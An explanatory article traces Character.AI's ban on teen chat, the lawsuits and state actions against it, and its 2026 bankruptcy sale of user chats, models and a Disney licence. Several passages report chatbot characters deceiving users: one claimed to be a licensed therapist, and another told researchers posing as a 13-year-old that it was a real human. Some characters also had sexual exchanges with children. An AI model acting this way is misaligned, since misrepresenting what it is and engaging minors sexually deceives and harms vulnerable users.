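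Others doubted that the ban would last. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the announcement promising in Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025). But he wanted a law to back it up, because companies such as Instagram had usually failed to keep similar promises made under pressure. In October 2026, with the app up for sale, state attorneys general criticized the ban as voluntary and reversible.

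Anand had more or less conceded the point a year earlier, when he told TIME that once the technology had improved enough, "we will bring those experiences back". His best answer to the states is that he also supported a law that would have taken the choice away from him. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, saw it as a strength that the ban was voluntary. She compared it to the age ratings that the film and video-game industries set for themselves. But a new owner of Character.AI could reopen chat to minors by changing a setting, while a film keeps its rating when its studio gets a new owner.

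### What Anand said in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anand was pitching the company to film studios as a partner. In *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, he described the app as what would result if "Roblox, TikTok, and Wattpad had a baby". Those are a games platform, a video app and a site for amateur fiction, all popular with teenagers. The ban on open-ended chat for minors helped his pitch, since a studio would not want its characters in private conversations with 14-year-olds.

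On teen safety, he said that the company had "entirely shut down chatbots for under-18" and that users had to be "age-verified 18 and above" to chat. This overstated the October 2025 plan, under which the app estimated most users' ages and required a document only from adults it had misclassified as minors. A child misclassified as an adult would have been able to keep chatting without having their age verified.

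Anand still supported Hawley's bill, the GUARD Act, which Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, co-sponsored. Anand now added that Apple's and Google's app stores should be the first to check users' ages. A store could check a user's age once for all apps, so families would not have to send documents to each company. App-store checks would also move much of the work, and some of the blame, to two much larger firms, but they would not cover people who used Character.AI through its website.

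For adults, the company still relied heavily on warnings. Pennsylvania had sued it over characters that allegedly practised medicine unlawfully. The company would not discuss the case, but in a statement sent after the interview it pointed to its disclaimers and said it told users not to rely on characters for professional advice. It also said it had robust internal reviews and tested features for possible misuse. In July 2025, CNN had found a character that called itself a licensed therapist above such a disclaimer. That summer, ParentsTogether's researchers, posing as a 13-year-old, asked a dermatologist character for advice, and it told them it was a real human.

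## Lawsuits, state investigations and the bankruptcy sale

Perella and Anand described safety as a duty the company had taken on. When families sued, the company's lawyers first argued that it could not be held legally liable for its characters' messages.

### Speech or a defective product

In January 2025 Character Technologies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. Its lawyers relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government. It also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power against it. American courts had dismissed suits by parents who blamed a suicide on a song or a role-playing game, and the lawyers argued that courts should treat conversations with a character the same way. They added that users had a right to receive this speech.

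The argument matched Perella's description of the app as entertainment. He was running the company at the time and had been its general counsel. If the argument had succeeded, families would have had little legal means of holding the company to its promises to protect teenagers. Still, defence lawyers usually raise every argument they have, and a company can honestly make such promises while arguing that a jury may not punish it for failing to keep them.

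Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its app to games and other media, but in her view it had not explained why words strung together by a language model counted as speech. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised a free-speech defence again later in the case.

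Conway also allowed claims under product liability, the law that holds manufacturers responsible for defective designs. She limited these to faults in the app itself, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, and excluded the ideas its characters expressed. This helped Garcia, whose complaint was partly about how the app worked even when its filters were working properly. A spokesperson responded by listing the company's safety features and repeating that it wanted the app to be "engaging and safe".

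### The mother's testimony

In September 2025 the mother of the Texas teenager who had complained to a character about his screen time testified to a Senate subcommittee as Jane Doe. She said the company had forced her family into arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge and jury. According to her, the company argued that her son had accepted terms at 15 that capped its liability at $100. She said it then refused to take part in the arbitration.

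The company denied offering her $100 or arguing that its liability in her case was limited to that amount. Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, replied that the company's terms limited liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. Both accounts could be true if the company enforced the arbitration clause in those terms but never invoked the liability cap.

Doe also said the company had made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team. If her account is right, the company put its defence ahead of the boy's health only weeks after Anand had called trust and safety "nonnegotiable", although defendants are normally entitled to question someone who accuses them of harm. Perella was chief legal officer by then, a post that normally includes supervising litigation, but how far he directed these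 tactics is unknown.

### Settlements and regulators

The settlements of January 2026 covered Garcia's case and those of families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The parties kept the terms private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the formal dismissal of Garcia's case to October. Because the case never reached a jury or an appeals court, another chatbot company can still argue that its model's output is protected speech.

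These agreements did not bind regulators. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered Character Technologies and six other companies to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on children, enforced age limits and made money from users' attention. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. Character Technologies said it looked forward to collaborating.

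Kentucky sued on 8 January 2026, a day after news of the settlements. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants alongside the company, though both had left about 17 months earlier, but does not name Perella or Anand. According to Jones, Kentucky alleges that the company failed to get parents' consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The company acknowledges in its documentation that it trains models on users' conversations, but this does not establish whether it hid the practice from children and parents.

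On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania took action over characters that allegedly practised medicine, and the company pointed to its disclaimers. Several other states had been investigating the company since Garcia sued. They had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

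### Why the money ran out

When the company filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, it told users about "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Colin Adams gave the court a fuller explanation the next day. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he described himself as both chief executive and a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser.

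The company took in $5.3 million in August 2026, its best month, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month. From January to August it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to Bot Mutiny. Computing cost about $7 million a month, half the 2024 figure but still more than the company's total revenue.

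These figures suggest that legal costs could explain only part of the monthly loss. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month, so even with no legal bills or other expenses, the company would have lost about $4 million in its best month. A large settlement might not appear in these monthly figures, so legal costs could still have used up much of its cash. But the business was losing money without them, as the company concedes in its own filings, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

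The legal trouble also hurt Character Technologies beyond the legal fees. With losses this large, the company needed new investors, and Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators put them off. Many employees quit because they doubted the company would last. The company probably needed rescuing because of the cost of its technology, and the legal trouble helps explain why no one rescued it.

Adams also reported that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. A year earlier, Anand had given an average of 75 minutes, when the app had about 20 million monthly users. Rijo notes that the declaration does not date the 120-minute average. If it was measured after the ban on open-ended chat for minors, the remaining adults were using the app very heavily. That would make them valuable to advertisers, but it would also strengthen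 concerns about adult dependence.

### Disney's licence

Disney made a $20 million stalking horse bid for Character.AI. A stalking horse bid is the first agreed offer in a bankruptcy sale, and it sets a minimum price that other bidders can try to beat in an auction. According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt at the time.

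A year earlier Disney had demanded that the company stop using its characters, complaining of copyright infringement and of chatbots that could harm children. It now bid for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims the company held, but not for the app. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) also mentions a services agreement with Disney dated 18 September, the day Disney announced that it was hiring Anand. Disney reportedly budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's staff, nine times its bid for the licence.

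Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidding rules on 4 November over the states' objections. Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, reports that a rival would have to offer at least $21.7 million and that Disney kept a $700,000 fee. Such fees normally compensate a first bidder who loses. The states got some changes around this time, including the removal of a clause that treated silence as consent.

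The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. This is normal in bankruptcy because few people would buy a failed business along with its debts and lawsuits. People with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. The terms of the sale were especially important to the states because a new owner might acquire the app without the old company's obligations.

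### A bidder with no name behind it

On 14 October, 40 attorneys general had told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, and had set out nine conditions. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the company included none of them in its draft contract for the app and other assets outside Disney's licence. A judge can still add conditions to the order approving a sale.

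Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC became the stalking horse bidder for the app on 14 November, a day after it was formed in Delaware. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists users' chats, the AI models, the app and its advertising accounts among the assets. Nobody outside the deal could tell who would control the chats, which was a problem. The company's age alone was not suspicious, because acquisition companies are often new and have no business of their own.

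Dupré reports that the company tried to keep the backer's identity secret, though the proposed sale included the conversations of adults whom the app had asked for identity documents. Shannon approved the bid on 24 November on condition that the company disclose the backer, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract also depended on a court order allowing users' chats to be moved without asking for their consent again, and that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. In October the company had assured users that its privacy policy still protected their information and reminded them that they could delete their accounts. The assurance was true at the time but gave them little information about what would happen after a sale.

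### What the attorneys general objected to

Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, opposed the sale of the chats. They argued that the buyer could use or resell the data as it liked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that each conversation would come with the user's profile and internet address and, for flagged users, a risk score the company had assigned. Some of the conversations were sexual exchanges with children. In others, users had discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors.

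The states quoted the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break such a promise. A judge may still approve one after a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, is appointed, unless someone shows that the sale would violate another law. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the plan "illegal under federal and California law", a claim that could block the sale if proven. The official who oversees bankruptcies in the district appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November.

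The company can justify transferring the chats to the buyer, but not freeing the buyer from the old privacy policy and the duty to honour requests to delete data. Its best argument is that it was selling a working app and the chats had to go with it. Without them, adults would lose characters they had talked to for years, and the end of teen chat had already shown how painful that can be. But users could keep their histories just as well if the buyer had to follow the old policy and delete data on request.

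Jones argues that deleting a child's conversations does not remove what a model has learned from them, and that a model can sometimes reveal personal details from its training data. The states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited FTC cases, including one against the weight-loss company WW International, in which the commission made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. The companies in those cases had agreed to settlements or orders, whereas no court has found that Character Technologies trained its models illegally. But Character Technologies told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from, so the question could be investigated before a sale.

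Destroying the models might also make the app worthless to a buyer and leave less money for creditors. The company had switched to open models that other developers trained, so a buyer could in principle rebuild from one of those. That would be slower and more expensive than taking over the existing models, and the characters might behave differently.

### The auction

Character Technologies announced the results on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs had won the app, brand and models, and Disney had won its licence for $20 million. A third company, Immersive Holdings, would get the app if the first sale fell through.

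Press reports gave different prices for the app because they counted different things. The $10 million was the cash part of the opening bid. The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, the figure in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's figure of more than $32 million also included "other valuable consideration" worth at least $7.3 million. In *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, Faisal (2026) gives both figures and identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund that Octave Advisors manages. Disney's $20 million is a payment for a separate deal.

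The auction more than doubled the cash for the app. Adams called the process "thorough and competitive", and the rise in price and the backup bidder support that description. He also said that "the safety of our community has remained a priority" and that the new owner was committed to upholding the company's standards. There is less evidence for these claims. The draft contract had left out the states' conditions, and a commitment in a press release does not bind a buyer as a court order would.

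### Whose accounts would stay behind

In the same announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs would not receive any accounts of under-18 users or their associated data. About a week earlier, the states had been objecting to the sale of more than 2.1 million minors' accounts. The exclusion is a real concession on their most serious complaint, and their pressure probably helped bring it about.

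How much it protects minors depends on how the company decides who is under 18. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a statement from Oregon's justice department, describes the 2.1 million accounts as "registered to minors". The buyer could therefore still receive the account of a child who gave a false birthdate, unless the company's age-estimation program had flagged it. The company has not published how many such accounts the program misses.

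The company's wording also appears to let it transfer the accounts of former minors, along with everything they wrote as children. Someone who joined at 15 in 2023, for example, is now an adult. The company could prevent this by excluding all messages sent before a user's eighteenth birthday, though it would still need to know the user's real birthdate. The company also did not say in the announcement whether it would delete the accounts it didn't transfer, or whether the models it was selling had been trained on data from them.

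Both sales still need Shannon's approval. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sales around 31 December if he approves them. He could approve them as they stand, refuse them, or require the buyer to accept duties towards users that the contract leaves out.
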